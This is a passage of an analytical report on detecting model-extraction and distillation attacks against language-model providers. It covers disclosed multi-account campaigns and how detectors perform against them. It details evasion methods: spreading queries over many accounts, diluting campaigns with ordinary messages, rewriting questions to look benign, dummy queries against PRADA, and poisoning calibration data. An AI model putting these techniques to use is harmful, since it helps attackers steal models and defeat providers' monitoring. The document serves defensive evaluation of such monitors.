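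Small calibration sets also make the threshold unreliable. The October benchmark calibrates on 16 benign batches, and the 95th percentile of 16 scores lies close to the highest one. The chance that a new benign batch exceeds the highest of 16 is 5.9% on average, but it depends on which 16 batches the researchers drew. In nine cases out of ten, it lies between 0.3% and 17%. Testing on more benign batches would reveal the true rate for the chosen threshold, but only more calibration data would bring that rate reliably close to 5%.

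The right unit for measuring false alarms depends on what could make the rate vary. For a detector that follows single accounts, differences between people matter most, so an evaluation needs many accounts. About 6,000 ordinary accounts without an alarm would support a claim that at most 0.05% of such accounts set it off. An evaluation of a population monitor needs many weeks of data. Adding a million queries from the same accounts in the same week would not help in either case.

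### What a realistic stream contains

A realistic benign stream keeps each account's queries together and in their original order, with their arrival times. It runs for months, so it includes holidays, exam periods and the arrival of customers whose interests are new to the detector. It also has to include the honest customers who look most like attackers: companies that send one template thousands of times, developers who rerun the same tests every night, teams that compare models on public benchmarks, and cars that photograph the same sign 30 times. An evaluation should report these customers' false-positive rates separately, because an average over many casual users hides them.

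WildChat, the public log used in Khilar's study, meets the requirements of order and duration. However, it contains conversations with a consumer chatbot, not automated traffic from companies that build products on a language model. It also identifies users by scrambled internet addresses instead of accounts. A university whose students share an address may look like one person with very broad interests, while someone who moves between home and office may look like two people. Most of Khilar's tests also leave out accounts with fewer than ten queries in a week. Providers have many such light users, who may set off more or fewer alarms than heavier users.

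Liu and colleagues name further gaps in their June data, including other languages, long conversations and queries that make the model use outside tools. Some users in a public log may also have been collecting answers to train a model, so a few of the alarms counted as false may be correct.

A provider's own logs would fill most of these gaps, but they are private. Khilar has published a script that computes the amount of benign coordination from query embeddings, account identifiers and the week of each query. A provider could run it and publish the result, along with the number of false alarms per 1,000 accounts each month, without releasing any customer's messages.

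## What changes when the queries come from many accounts?

A detector that watches each account separately can be fast on every account and still let an attacker collect millions of answers. Suppose that the attacker divides $N$ queries equally among $K$ accounts, and that the provider closes each account at its first alarm, after $d$ attack queries. The attacker still receives

$$K \times \min\left(\frac{N}{K},\, d\right)$$

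answers. With a delay of 130 queries, about what PRADA needed on digits, 24,000 accounts would yield up to 3.1 million answers. The delay per account is 130. The delay per campaign, counted over all accounts until the first alarm on any of them, is about 3.1 million if the accounts send at the same pace, because they then reach query 130 together. If the attacker uses them one after another, the first alarm comes after only 130 queries, but it exposes a single account and the next one takes over.

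An attacker who uses enough accounts may never trigger an alarm. A detector that makes no decision before an account's 1,500th query never tests an account that stops at 1,499. Liu and colleagues used a window of that size for MMD in June, and an attacker could send 100,000 queries untested with 67 accounts. With a minimum of 100 queries, as in VarDetect, the attacker would need 1,011 accounts. A smaller minimum forces the attacker to open more accounts, but each decision then rests on less evidence.

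### Campaigns that companies have disclosed

In 2026, several language-model companies described campaigns that used many accounts. The figures and the attributions to particular laboratories are the companies' own. The companies usually speak of *distillation*, which means training a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, and they count *exchanges*, each a prompt with its reply.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes larger campaigns and attributes the largest, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July, to Alibaba. The last column of the table below gives exchanges per account.

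| Campaign, as Anthropic describes it | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories together, February report | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
| Moonshot's part of that total | over 3.4 million | hundreds | at least 3,400 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 in one day |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests, ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 |
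| Zhipu, extraction of reasoning, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | about 2,800 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 270 |

An account with the average 670 exchanges never fills a window of 1,500, although PRADA or a detector with batches of 50 could have tested it. But Moonshot made at least 3,400 exchanges per account, enough to fill two windows, which leaves roughly 560 per account for the other two laboratories.

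Moonshot's relay is at the other extreme. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own model's. The average account sent about six requests a day, so it needed nine days to fill one batch of 50 and never reached query 111, where PRADA runs its first test on digits. The requests also came from real customers, so their content gives a detector little evidence of extraction.

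At the pace of the busiest day, each of Alibaba's accounts would have filled a window of 1,500 queries in under two days, so the attacker is very unlikely to have opened them to stay below a minimum sample. Rate limits and bans are more likely reasons. When Anthropic banned a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. In February, Anthropic described resellers of access who replace every banned account with a new one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

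The other companies have published less. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* summarises a February report in which Google described one campaign of over 100,000 prompts, aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini model in languages other than English. That is less than a thousandth of the Alibaba total, but about as many queries as the full attacks in the PRADA study. OpenAI complained to a committee of the US Congress about networks of unauthorised resellers. Computer Weekly also notes that the same companies face accusations of training on other people's work without permission. The counts may still be right, but the companies publish them during a political dispute. Anthropic, for instance, uses its February figures to argue for export controls on chips.

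Traffic is also a poor measure of what a surrogate gains. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls quantity a crude measure of impact and notes that training on another model's answers sometimes makes the new model worse. In the same ten days as the extraction in the table, Zhipu had a total of over 3 million exchanges with Claude, and Anthropic says Zhipu used most of them to clean up answers it had already collected. The count can also be too low. SenseTime, another Chinese laboratory, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A buyer of transcripts sends no queries, so there is no attack stream to detect and no detection delay to measure.

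The disclosed campaigns are also only the ones that somebody found, mostly with evidence from outside the queries. In February, Anthropic relied on internet addresses, request metadata and technical infrastructure, and in DeepSeek's case it also noticed shared payment methods and synchronised timing. Alibaba's pipeline put the same fixed prompt into every request, which a plain text search could find. These cases show how large a campaign can become, but not what share of campaigns are detected, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed. They also provide very little evidence of how a detector that sees only queries would have done.

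### Testing accounts one at a time or together

Khilar starts where that outside evidence ends, with a provider that sees every query but can't link the accounts. The concentration score from the simulation with an image classifier, on which unrelated queries score 1, shows why dividing a campaign works. If an attacker divides a campaign with score $S$ at random among $K$ accounts, each account alone scores about

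$$1 + \frac{S-1}{K}$$

A typical attack in that simulation scores 28. If the attacker divides it among 100 accounts, each account scores 1.27, close to an ordinary customer's score. Together, the 100 accounts still score 28, but a test of individual accounts never computes that combined score.

The same thing happened on real chatbot traffic. Khilar tried to detect the 50 colluding accounts, each as active as a typical user, with tests of single accounts and tests of the whole population. The table shows the share of development weeks in which each test detected the campaign.

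| Campaign | Basic population monitor | Test of all traffic together | MMD on all traffic | Test of single accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions | 93% | 71% | 60% | at most 1% |
| Programming tasks | 62% | 46% | 32% | 0% |
| General instructions | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| False alarms, share of benign weeks | 0.7% | 4.1% | 11.6% | 5.3% |

The single-account test raised an alarm in 5.3% of benign weeks but caught at most 1% of campaigns. Unusual but honest users triggered most of its alarms. Those alarms would have occurred without the campaign, so they don't count as detections. Two other methods, Fraudar and a test that combines weak signs from many accounts, did no better.

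In the 17 untouched weeks, the three population monitors detected the mathematics campaign in 86, 97 and 100% of cases, with false alarms in just under 2% of weeks. By the first weekly alarm, each account had typically sent only 33 queries, fewer than any detector in the other three evaluations needs to test an account.

That success covers a narrow case, because the unmodified campaign in the final test used only mathematics questions. In the development weeks, the basic monitor missed almost every campaign of general instructions, whose topics are as varied as ordinary traffic. This suggests that varied topics make a campaign much harder to detect. The disclosed campaigns aimed mostly at programming, tool use and reasoning, so they probably fall between the first two rows and the third. A fixed prompt like Alibaba's would help the monitor. When Khilar placed one template in front of every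 mathematics question, the basic version caught 94% of campaigns, against 79% for the plain questions.

An alarm can also detect a campaign but identify only some of its accounts. When the basic monitor raised an alarm, 94 to 100% of the accounts in the flagged group were colluders, but the group held only 12 to 31% of all the colluders. A provider who closed those accounts would leave at least two thirds of the colluding accounts active. An evaluation with many accounts therefore needs to report how many of the attacker's accounts the alarm identifies, as well as the delay.

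### When the attackers are a small share of the accounts

In all these tests, the 50 colluders made up between 14% and 50% of the monitored accounts, which makes detection easier. If every account sends the same number of queries, a mathematics campaign with 14% of the accounts raises the topic's share of the traffic from 1.48% to about 15%. Fifty accounts among 100,000 raise it only to 1.53%, an increase that a homework deadline could easily cause.

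Khilar then tested populations of 1,000 and 2,500 accounts in which 0.4 to 2.5% of the accounts were part of a campaign, and found no detector that stayed within its false-alarm target and still caught a useful fraction of campaigns. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report would exceed 2.5% of a population only if it had fewer than 960,000 accounts. For the 5,380 relay accounts, the population would have to be smaller than about 215,000.

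A further experiment distinguishes between two possible reasons for the failure by keeping the campaign at 50 accounts and 1,640 mathematics questions while the population grows. It pools weeks of traffic from across the year to get enough accounts. The rates are optimistic because the experiment sets each threshold on the same benign windows it uses for the test, which no real provider can do.

| Accounts | Colluders' share | Basic monitor | Hollowed selection | The 50 colluders, if somebody pointed them out |
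|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 0% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 0% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 3% | 100% |

The last column gives the detection rate when the monitor scores exactly the colluding accounts. This rate stays at 100% as the population grows from 250 to 10,000 accounts, so the campaign remains just as unusual. Detection fails in large populations because the monitor picks the wrong group to score. Hollowed selection was the best monitor in the small populations, but from 2,500 accounts upward, the group it picked contained no colluders.

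Random noise is not to blame. For a shared direction to stand out from noise, the colluders' deviations from normal traffic need an average cosine similarity $\rho$ (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated) of more than about

$$\rho_{\min} = \frac{\sqrt{A/r}}{K}$$

where $A$ is the number of accounts, $K$ the number of colluders and $r$ the length of the list that describes each account, here 600. With 50 colluders among 10,000 accounts, the minimum is 0.08. The measured similarity was between 0.49 and 0.61. Even among 100,000 accounts the minimum would be only 0.26.

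In the larger populations, some groups of honest accounts agreed with one another more strongly than the colluders did, so the colluders' direction ranked between second and ninth in strength. Hollowed selection missed it because it examines only the strongest direction. Multi-outlier selection examines up to twenty directions, and it found the campaign in 93 to 100% of windows at every size.

That result still depended on thresholds set with hindsight. With thresholds set only from past traffic, the best version raised false alarms in 5% of windows instead of 1%, in populations of 5,000 to about 7,500 accounts, and caught 53 to 100% of unmodified campaigns. At one test a week, a 5% rate would give two or three false alarms a year, which a provider might accept. The rate in a real week would probably be higher, because these pooled populations understate the coordination among honest users.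 In an earlier experiment with populations pooled over several weeks, false-alarm rates ranged from 14 to 90%.

The 2.5% boundary also depends on the size of the population. If the share of colluders stays constant, a larger population contains more of them, and the minimum similarity falls. With 5,000 colluders among a million accounts, again 0.5%, the minimum would be 0.008 instead of 0.08. Nobody has tested a population of that size, so it is unknown whether the campaign would also outrank the honest groups.

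A provider could try to raise the colluders' share by monitoring smaller groups of accounts, but the result depends on how it chooses the groups. Khilar divided a population into small windows that each contained one colluder, and every detector failed in all 352 tests, because a single colluder has nobody to coordinate with. Grouping accounts by something the attackers have in common would instead put colluders together. Most of the accounts in Moonshot's relay appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, so a monitor for new accounts from those two countries would have covered a group with a much higher share of colluders than a monitor for all customers.

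### Starting from accounts already linked

Colluding accounts are far easier to find if other evidence has already exposed some of them. Khilar assumed that the provider knew 30% of the colluders, perhaps from a shared payment card, and added the 50 accounts whose behaviour was most similar to theirs. This recovered 96 to 100% of all colluders in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, where hollowed selection alone found almost none.

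The experiment favored the provider, which knew that the campaign had 50 accounts and used thresholds set with hindsight. Thirty percent of 50 is 15 accounts, which leaves 35 to find. If all 50 additions are new, at least 15 of them, or 30%, must be honest accounts that are wrongly suspected. A provider who doesn't know the size of the campaign has to guess where to stop, and a guess that is too high puts more honest customers under suspicion.

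The known accounts must also belong to the attacker. Anthropic writes that proxy services often use credentials stolen from legitimate companies. Such an account carries some of the company's own traffic, so a search for similar accounts could lead to the company's competitors instead of the attacker.

Linked accounts may be most useful after a ban. When Alibaba's traffic moved to a second pool of accounts, the provider already had nearly 5,000 examples of that traffic. A query monitor that uses these examples has to recognise a known campaign, which is much easier than discovering an unknown one.

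### What a reduction of 90 to 99% measures

The only figure for the effect of a provider's defences on real attackers comes from Anthropic. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company said on 12 October 2026 that new measures had made the number of *reasoning tokens* that distillers extract "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and reasoning tokens make up the text in which Claude works through a problem before it answers.

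So the figure measures the volume of one kind of output, not the number of attacks or accounts. A distiller who collected only Claude's final answers would not affect it. The surrogates in the evaluations above all learned from answers, so the figure does not measure the kind of extraction those evaluations tested.

A 90% cut also lets through ten times as much as a 99% cut. If the same range applied to the exchanges in the Alibaba campaign, between 1.5 and 15 million would remain. A tenfold cut in data can also reduce the capability gained by much less than tenfold. In Khilar's experiment with a small model that could hardly do mathematics, 1,000 answers gave 47% of the gain from 10,000.

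The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that three groups of measures contributed to the drop, which it calls an estimate. Anthropic restricted the movement of reasoning data between accounts, introduced a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and used bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries against persistent abusers. The Tribune does not report how much each contributed. In September, Anthropic had described how distillers saved an encoded reference to Claude's reasoning in one session and got Claude to write the reasoning out in another. The first measure seems to block this method, and it doesn't depend on detecting anyone. It could account for most of the drop, in which case we can learn little about the classifier from the figure.

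The classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, but neither newspaper says what is being counted. If it is requests, a busy honest customer could trigger the classifier regularly, and one who triggered it often enough to look like a persistent abuser might have to pay for the blocked queries. The Straits Times also reports that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts. That shows effort, but resellers replace banned accounts, and the report doesn't say how many answers each account had collected before it was banned. Neither newspaper reports a detection delay, per account or per campaign.

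The figure also leaves open how much extraction has moved to accounts that Anthropic has not found. Let $D_0$ and $D_1$ be the reasoning tokens that known distillers extracted before and after the change, and $U_0$ and $U_1$ the tokens that unknown ones extracted. If Anthropic can count only the known distillers, it reports

$$1 - \frac{D_1}{D_0} \qquad \text{while the true reduction is} \qquad 1 - \frac{D_1 + U_1}{D_0 + U_0}$$

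Suppose that known distillers fall from 100 units to 5, while unknown ones rise from 20 to 55 because some attackers have found a way around the classifier. The reported reduction counts only known distillers and is 95%, but the total falls from 120 to 60, so the true reduction is 50%. If the evaluation also uses the classifier to identify distillers, every attacker who learns to evade it increases the reported reduction.

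Anthropic's own reports give reasons to expect such movement. Alibaba's traffic moved to other accounts soon after the ban. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic within 24 hours of a new Claude model appearing. Zhipu gave up on Anthropic's Fable model because of its stronger safeguards and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. If the October measures push a distiller to a competitor in the same way, Anthropic's count falls by the full amount, but the distiller still gets a surrogate.

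## What happens when the attacker knows the detector?

Attackers who lose their accounts can open new ones or turn to another company's model. They can also change their queries so that the detector no longer flags them. How well that works depends on what they know about the detector, and the published tests assume very different amounts of knowledge.

### Degrees of adaptation

An attacker who knows only that some detector exists can send fewer queries per account or mix them with ordinary ones, since a faint signal is hard for almost any detector to pick up. An attacker who also knows which statistic the detector uses and how it works can compare planned queries with the pattern it is meant to detect. One who knows the threshold as well can work out in advance whether those queries will set off the alarm.

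An attacker can influence calibration without knowing the detector's statistic, because the attacker's queries may be in the traffic from which the provider learns what is normal.

| What the attacker knows or controls | Tests |
|---|---|
| A detector exists | Khilar: ordinary messages in every colluding account; Liu and colleagues: attack queries as a small share of the window |
| The method | Liu and colleagues: altered choice of queries; Khilar: a campaign adjusted to the basic monitor's statistic |
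| The method and the threshold | Juuti and colleagues: extra queries to satisfy PRADA |
| Part of the calibration data | Liu and colleagues and Khilar |

In an evaluation, overestimating what the attacker knows is safer than underestimating it. Cryptographers follow Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A detector's closest equivalent to a key is its threshold, but this is hard to keep secret because each account the provider closes helps the attacker estimate it. Juuti and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that the attacker knows PRADA's threshold too.

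### The estimated price of evading PRADA

The simulated attacker runs one of the original attacks and adds dummy queries, which are not used to train the surrogate but bring the distribution of distances between queries back towards a bell curve.

| Victim model and attack | Attack queries | Extra queries | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Papernot | 1,600 | 14,274 | 890% |
| MNIST, T-RND | 1,600 | 4,764 | 300% |
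| MNIST, Tramèr | 10,000 | 79,980 | 800% |
| GTSRB, Papernot | 6,680 | 41,160 | 620% |
| GTSRB, T-RND | 6,680 | 19,986 | 300% |
| GTSRB, Color | 6,680 | 39,972 | 600% |
| GTSRB, Tramèr | 10,000 | 99,990 | 1,000% |

Juuti and colleagues estimated the number of extra queries without sending any. They added made-up distances to the real ones to keep the Shapiro–Wilk statistic above the threshold, and counted each added distance as one query. A real attacker would need an image for each of these distances, and the victim model would have to put that image in the right class. Images that missed the required distance would have to be replaced, so the true number of queries should be higher, which is why the researchers call their estimate a lower bound. They tried several ways of producing suitable images, but none fooled PRADA, and in one case the search became too slow after about 50 images.

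The bound may not be tight. Most of the counts are very close to three, six, eight or ten times the length of the attack, so the researchers may have raised the count in whole multiples of that length. A finer search might find a smaller count.

It also covers only attackers who use dummy queries to evade detection. At a threshold of 0.87, PRADA missed the T-RND attack on traffic signs even though the attack used no dummy queries, because its step size was large. Juuti and colleagues warn that changing the step size to avoid detection may make the surrogate worse. But T-RND had by far the best targeted transfer of the attacks that start from natural traffic signs, so it did not sacrifice performance to evade detection at that threshold. Juuti and colleagues also concede that an attacker with enough accounts can get around PRADA.

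Extra queries hurt an attacker only when queries are scarce. With a budget of $B$ and $o$ dummy queries for every useful one, the attacker gets

$$\frac{B}{1+o}$$

useful answers. An increase of 900% turns 10,000 queries into 1,000 useful ones. On Khilar's learning curve for mathematics, which comes from a different kind of model and serves only as an illustration, that would cut the gain from 15.9 points to 7.5. An attacker with a budget the size of the largest disclosed campaigns would just pay.

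### SEAT, HODA and VarDetect

Only attackers who send similar images need 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts to evade SEAT. Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2021) point out in *HODA* that SEAT is ineffective against an attacker who sends natural photographs that don't resemble one another, as Knockoff Nets does.

Switching to an attack that SEAT doesn't detect can even improve the surrogate. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues copied a classifier of small photographs with 50,000 queries per attack. Two attacks that derive new images from a few originals produced surrogates with accuracies of 41% and 43%, while Knockoff Nets reached 79% or 80%, depending on the photographs used. An attacker who knows about SEAT and has a large collection of photographs can therefore use Knockoff Nets to avoid detection and nearly double the surrogate's accuracy. An evaluation that only modifies the weaker attacks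 will overstate how much evading the detector hinders such an attacker.

HODA, the detector in that study, keeps copies of the victim model from different stages of its training. An image is easy if the early copies already give it the final label, and hard if only later copies do. Benign users send many easy images and the tested attacks send very few, so HODA compares each user's mix of easy and hard images with the normal mix. With 100 images it detects both Knockoff Nets and the attacks that derive images from one another, so switching between them doesn't help the attacker. Those results are for the standard form of each attack. The attacker knows the victim's architecture and training settings, which help in training a surrogate but don't reveal how the detector works.

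Pal and colleagues state that VarDetect detects two classes of attacker who know that the provider uses it. The significance of this result depends on how much those attackers gave up to avoid detection. It would be impressive to catch attackers who sacrificed half of the surrogate's quality to hide, but those who made only a minor change are easy to catch.

### An altered attack on a text classifier

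Liu and colleagues measured both sides of this exchange in their June study. The attack, MeaeQ, uses Wikipedia text to copy a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. In two altered versions, the attacker knows the MMD detection method and chooses queries that appear more benign under that method.

| Version of the attack | Windows with an alarm, 5% attack traffic | Windows with an alarm, 10% or more | Surrogate's accuracy | Agreement with the victim |
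|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 100% | 76.4% | 78.3% |
| Regularised | 70% | 100% | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| Projection | 78% | 100% | 67.1% | 70.9% |

The regularised version gains the attacker little and makes the surrogate much less accurate. With a 5% share and independent windows, the first alarm comes after an average of about 89 attack queries for the original and 107 for the regularised version. The attacker gets about 18 more answers, but the surrogate's accuracy falls by nine points. Since guessing gets about half of the reviews right, this is roughly a third of the surrogate's advantage over guessing.

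The projection version offers an even worse trade-off, and its effect on detection could easily be due to chance. With the study's usual 50 windows per setting, 84% is 42 windows and 78% is 39, a difference of only three. Even the seven-window difference between the original and regularised versions is not conclusive.

It is also unclear why accuracy fell by nine points. MeaeQ is designed to pick informative queries, so any rule that interferes with its choices could reduce accuracy, even if the rule has nothing to do with detection. A surrogate trained on randomly chosen Wikipedia text would help to settle this. Liu and colleagues call their test representative rather than exhaustive, and they expect stronger attackers to search larger sets of queries or preserve more of the surrogate's quality. The test covers only one attack on one two-class problem, which is too little to estimate how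 much more quality those attackers could preserve.

Reducing attack queries to 5% of a window is itself an adaptation, and an easy one to think of. Across all fourteen pairs of attack and normal text, MMD caught 93.7% of windows with a 10% share of attack queries but only 59.0% with a 5% share. The number of extra queries the attacker must send depends on who sends the other 95%. If the window covers one account, the attacker sends 19 ordinary queries for each useful one, an increase of 1,900%, well above anything in the PRADA table. If the window pools many customers, they supply the ordinary queries and the attacker sends no extra ones.

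### Hiding a campaign among ordinary messages

In Khilar's tests, the colluding accounts send ordinary messages in place of half of their mathematics questions. The total number of queries stays the same, so the attacker always gets half as many mathematics answers.

| Monitor | Plain campaign, development weeks | Half ordinary messages, development weeks | Plain campaign, untouched weeks | Half ordinary messages, untouched weeks |
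|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 85% | 21 to 24% | 86% | 0% |
| Multi-outlier selection | 100% | 36 to 42% | 97% | 0% |
| Hollowed selection | 100% | 44 to 48% | 100% | 50 to 57% |

Mixing in ordinary messages makes each account's deviation from normal traffic smaller but hardly changes its direction. Hollowed selection uses only the direction, so it still picks out the right accounts. Its detection rate in the held-out weeks was 89% with a second text encoder, and 96% when the windows held the whole week's population, including less active accounts. The other two monitors detected none of the diluted campaigns in the held-out weeks, although both had seemed to catch a useful fraction of them in the development data, so development results can be misleading.

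Attackers who knew more about the basic monitor weakened it further. Khilar reduced weekly detection from 80% to 31% by adjusting a campaign to the monitor's statistic, without using any ordinary messages. Khilar's tables of surrogate quality omit this campaign, so its effect on the attacker's surrogate is unknown. In another test, the attacker exploited the way the monitor selects accounts. The detection rate stayed at 92%, but the monitor flagged five expendable accounts and none of the other 45. A provider who looked only at the detection rate would have missed this. Hollowed selection resisted that attack and still flagged about half of the accounts the attacker wanted to protect.

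How much the attacker loses through dilution depends on the surrogate. SmolLM2-360M, a small model with almost no ability in mathematics, learned nothing useful from the ordinary messages.

| Queries | Gain, plain campaign | Gain, half ordinary messages | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5 points | 3.9 points | 48% |
| 3,000 | 10.4 points | 7.6 points | 27% |
| 10,000 | 15.9 points | 12.1 points | 24% |

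A diluted campaign taught one student model about as much as an undiluted campaign half the size. An attacker with a larger query budget loses less by hiding this way, because the learning curve flattens. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which could already do some of the mathematics, gained 9.8 points from 100 queries with or without dilution.

Khilar also built campaigns that no monitor caught at a useful rate. One consisted entirely of real users' messages, half of them on mathematics, and raised SmolLM2-360M's score by 2.2 points with 3,000 queries. In another, a language model rewrote mathematics problems to sound like real users' messages. That campaign gained 4.4 points, which was 42% of the plain campaign's gain, and no other undetected campaign kept a larger share.

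The 42% is the best result from a few attempts, though, not an upper limit. It comes from one small surrogate, one benchmark and two training runs, and 4.4 points are about 18 of 400 problems. The attacker's main difficulty was a shortage of questions that were both useful and convincing. The rewritten campaign was statistically worth only 151 different questions, and the model that wrote them was small. A better model would presumably have written more useful and convincing questions. A company that forwards its own customers' requests, as Anthropic says Moonshot did, has a supply of convincing questions that grows with its customer base.

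Hollowed selection caught the campaign of real messages in at most 4% of weeks at a 1% threshold, but a randomly chosen window with the campaign scored higher than a randomly chosen benign window 97% of the time, so a test that adds up evidence over several weeks might catch it. Part of the difference in scores could be artificial. Colluding accounts that sent a random selection of real messages also outscored benign windows 88% of the time, probably because no real person has interests as broad as a random sample of everybody's messages.

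### Detection and surrogate quality from the same attack

Detection rate and surrogate accuracy must come from the same queries, because each change to an attack affects both. The original version of MeaeQ had a detection rate of 84% and a surrogate accuracy of 76.4%, while the regularised version had 70% and 67.4%. Combining the regularised version's detection rate with the original's accuracy would describe an attacker who is hard to detect and has a good surrogate, which no attacker in the experiment achieved. Combining the original's detection rate with the regularised version's accuracy would make the detector look better than it is.

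An attacker will choose whichever version leaves the best surrogate. If $K_v(\tau)$ is the capability at alarm for version $v$ at threshold $\tau$, computed from that version's own delays and its own learning curve, the value that matters to the provider is

$$K^*(\tau) = \max_v K_v(\tau)$$

Khilar's results are complete enough to compare a few versions. The table gives SmolLM2-360M's gain at the median first weekly alarm, or its gain without an alarm if there was none. The figures for the plain and diluted campaigns use the untouched weeks.

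| Campaign | Basic monitor | Hollowed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.8 points, week 1 | 8.8 points, week 1 |
| Half ordinary messages | At least 12.1 points, no alarm in 16 weeks | 5.6 points, week 1 |
| Rewritten questions, 3,000 queries | 4.4 points, no alarm | 4.4 points, no alarm |

An attacker does better against the basic monitor by diluting the campaign. This detector therefore allows at least 12.1 points of capability, and a test with only the plain campaign underestimates it at 8.8. Dilution hurts the attacker against hollowed selection, because the alarm still comes in the first week and half of the queries up to then have taught the surrogate nothing.

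The bottom row changes how the 42% should be interpreted. The campaign that escaped every monitor gained only half as much as the plain campaign that hollowed selection caught in its first week. As long as an attacker can keep the answers and doesn't mind losing the accounts, the plain campaign is the better choice, even though it gets caught. Stealth would be better only if the provider could act much sooner, or if the attacker could find a far larger supply of convincing questions.

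### Attacks on the calibration data

All of these comparisons assume that the provider set up its detector using traffic free of attack queries. To test what happens when that assumption is false, Liu and colleagues added attack queries to the benign reference pool and recalculated the MMD threshold.

| Attack queries in the reference pool | Benign windows with an alarm | Windows with 5% attack traffic | Windows with 10% attack traffic | Windows with only attack traffic |
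|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% | 100% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% | 100% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% | 100% |

The numbers look erratic, but the MMD formula explains nearly all of them. If attack queries make up a share $\rho$ of the window and a share $c$ of the reference, the benign part largely cancels, and

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(\text{window}, \text{reference}) = (\rho - c)^2 \, \mathrm{MMD}^2(\text{attack}, \text{benign})$$

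The alarm rate depends only on the gap between the two shares. Four combinations in the table have a gap of five percentage points, and their alarm rates are 59.7, 62.7, 57.4 and 62.6%. The two with a gap of ten points have rates of 90.0 and 93.9%. When the shares are equal, the detector almost never raises an alarm.

If an attack was already running when the provider collected the reference data, the detector raises no alarm while the attack continues at the same share. If the attack stops, most of the clean windows that follow will set off false alarms, so the provider would at least notice that something was wrong. Contamination of 1% is harder to spot because it halves the detection rate for the most diluted attacks without changing the false-positive rate.

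Khilar tested campaigns that grew steadily through the eight weeks of calibration. In the development weeks, the basic monitor caught 12% of these campaigns at full volume, compared with 95% of those that began abruptly. In the untouched weeks, with thresholds set from all earlier weeks, detection fell from 80% to 2% for the basic monitor, from 89% to 0% for multi-outlier selection, and from 98% to 32% for hollowed selection.

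Contaminated calibration data makes Khilar's monitors miss attacks without any visible sign, whereas heavy contamination makes the MMD test raise false alarms. Liu and colleagues set the MMD threshold by comparing batches from the same contaminated pool. These batches resemble one another as much as clean batches do, so contamination shifts the reference but barely changes the threshold. In Khilar's design, the contaminated weeks also supply some of the high scores used to set the threshold, which can raise it, and users don't complain when a threshold is too high. Khilar's colluders make up at least 14% of the accounts, so they contaminate the calibration weeks far more heavily than the 1% contamination that went unnoticed in the MMD test.

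A longer history offers little protection. Contaminated windows determine a 1% threshold once they make up more than 1% of the history. If every week supplies the same number of windows, the history would have to span 800 weeks, or about 15 years, for eight contaminated weeks to make up only 1% of it.

Both studies recommend keeping some trusted reference data that new traffic cannot alter. When Khilar used reference data from only the early weeks, the basic monitor caught 44% of the slow campaigns instead of 12%, but false alarms rose to 5.2% of windows because ordinary traffic had changed. Human review can also let attack data into the training set. Pal and colleagues suggest that after a false alarm the provider may add that user's images to VarDetect's training data. If the reviewer has wrongly cleared an attacker, the detector learns to accept the attack.

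An attacker who starts slowly needs more time but gives up few answers. A campaign that grows evenly to 1,640 queries a week over eight weeks collects about 7,000 answers in that time, enough for a gain of roughly 14 points on the learning curve of SmolLM2-360M. Khilar's detection rates apply to the campaign at full volume, so it is unknown how many of those answers an earlier alarm would have prevented. If no alarm came during the eight weeks, the attacker would end up with a better surrogate than from any other campaign tested against hollowed selection.

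## Can a test without an adaptive attacker support a claim of protection?

Most published detection rates come from attacks that were not adapted to the detector. How much that matters depends on what the provider wants to claim. "Our detector works" can mean at least four things, which the table lists from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
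| Separation | The detector tells these recorded attack streams apart from these recorded benign streams | Detection and false-positive rates, with their units, on fresh streams |
| Known tools | It catches named, unmodified attack tools before the surrogate reaches a stated capability, at a stated false-positive rate | Streams in their original order, surrogates trained on the answers up to the alarm, and a realistic benign stream |
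| Cost | It multiplies the price of a surrogate of stated quality by a stated factor | The cheapest attack with the detector and the cheapest without it, in the same currency |
| Protection | No attacker of a stated kind gets a surrogate above a stated quality | A proof, or determined attempts to beat the detector, described so that a reader can judge them |

The June study by Liu and colleagues is good evidence for a separation claim, since the MMD test almost never confused windows of pure attack queries with benign ones. The researchers also write that the method works in practical deployments against attackers who spread their queries over several accounts and over time. But the test windows had no accounts or time order, so the study provides no evidence for this second claim.

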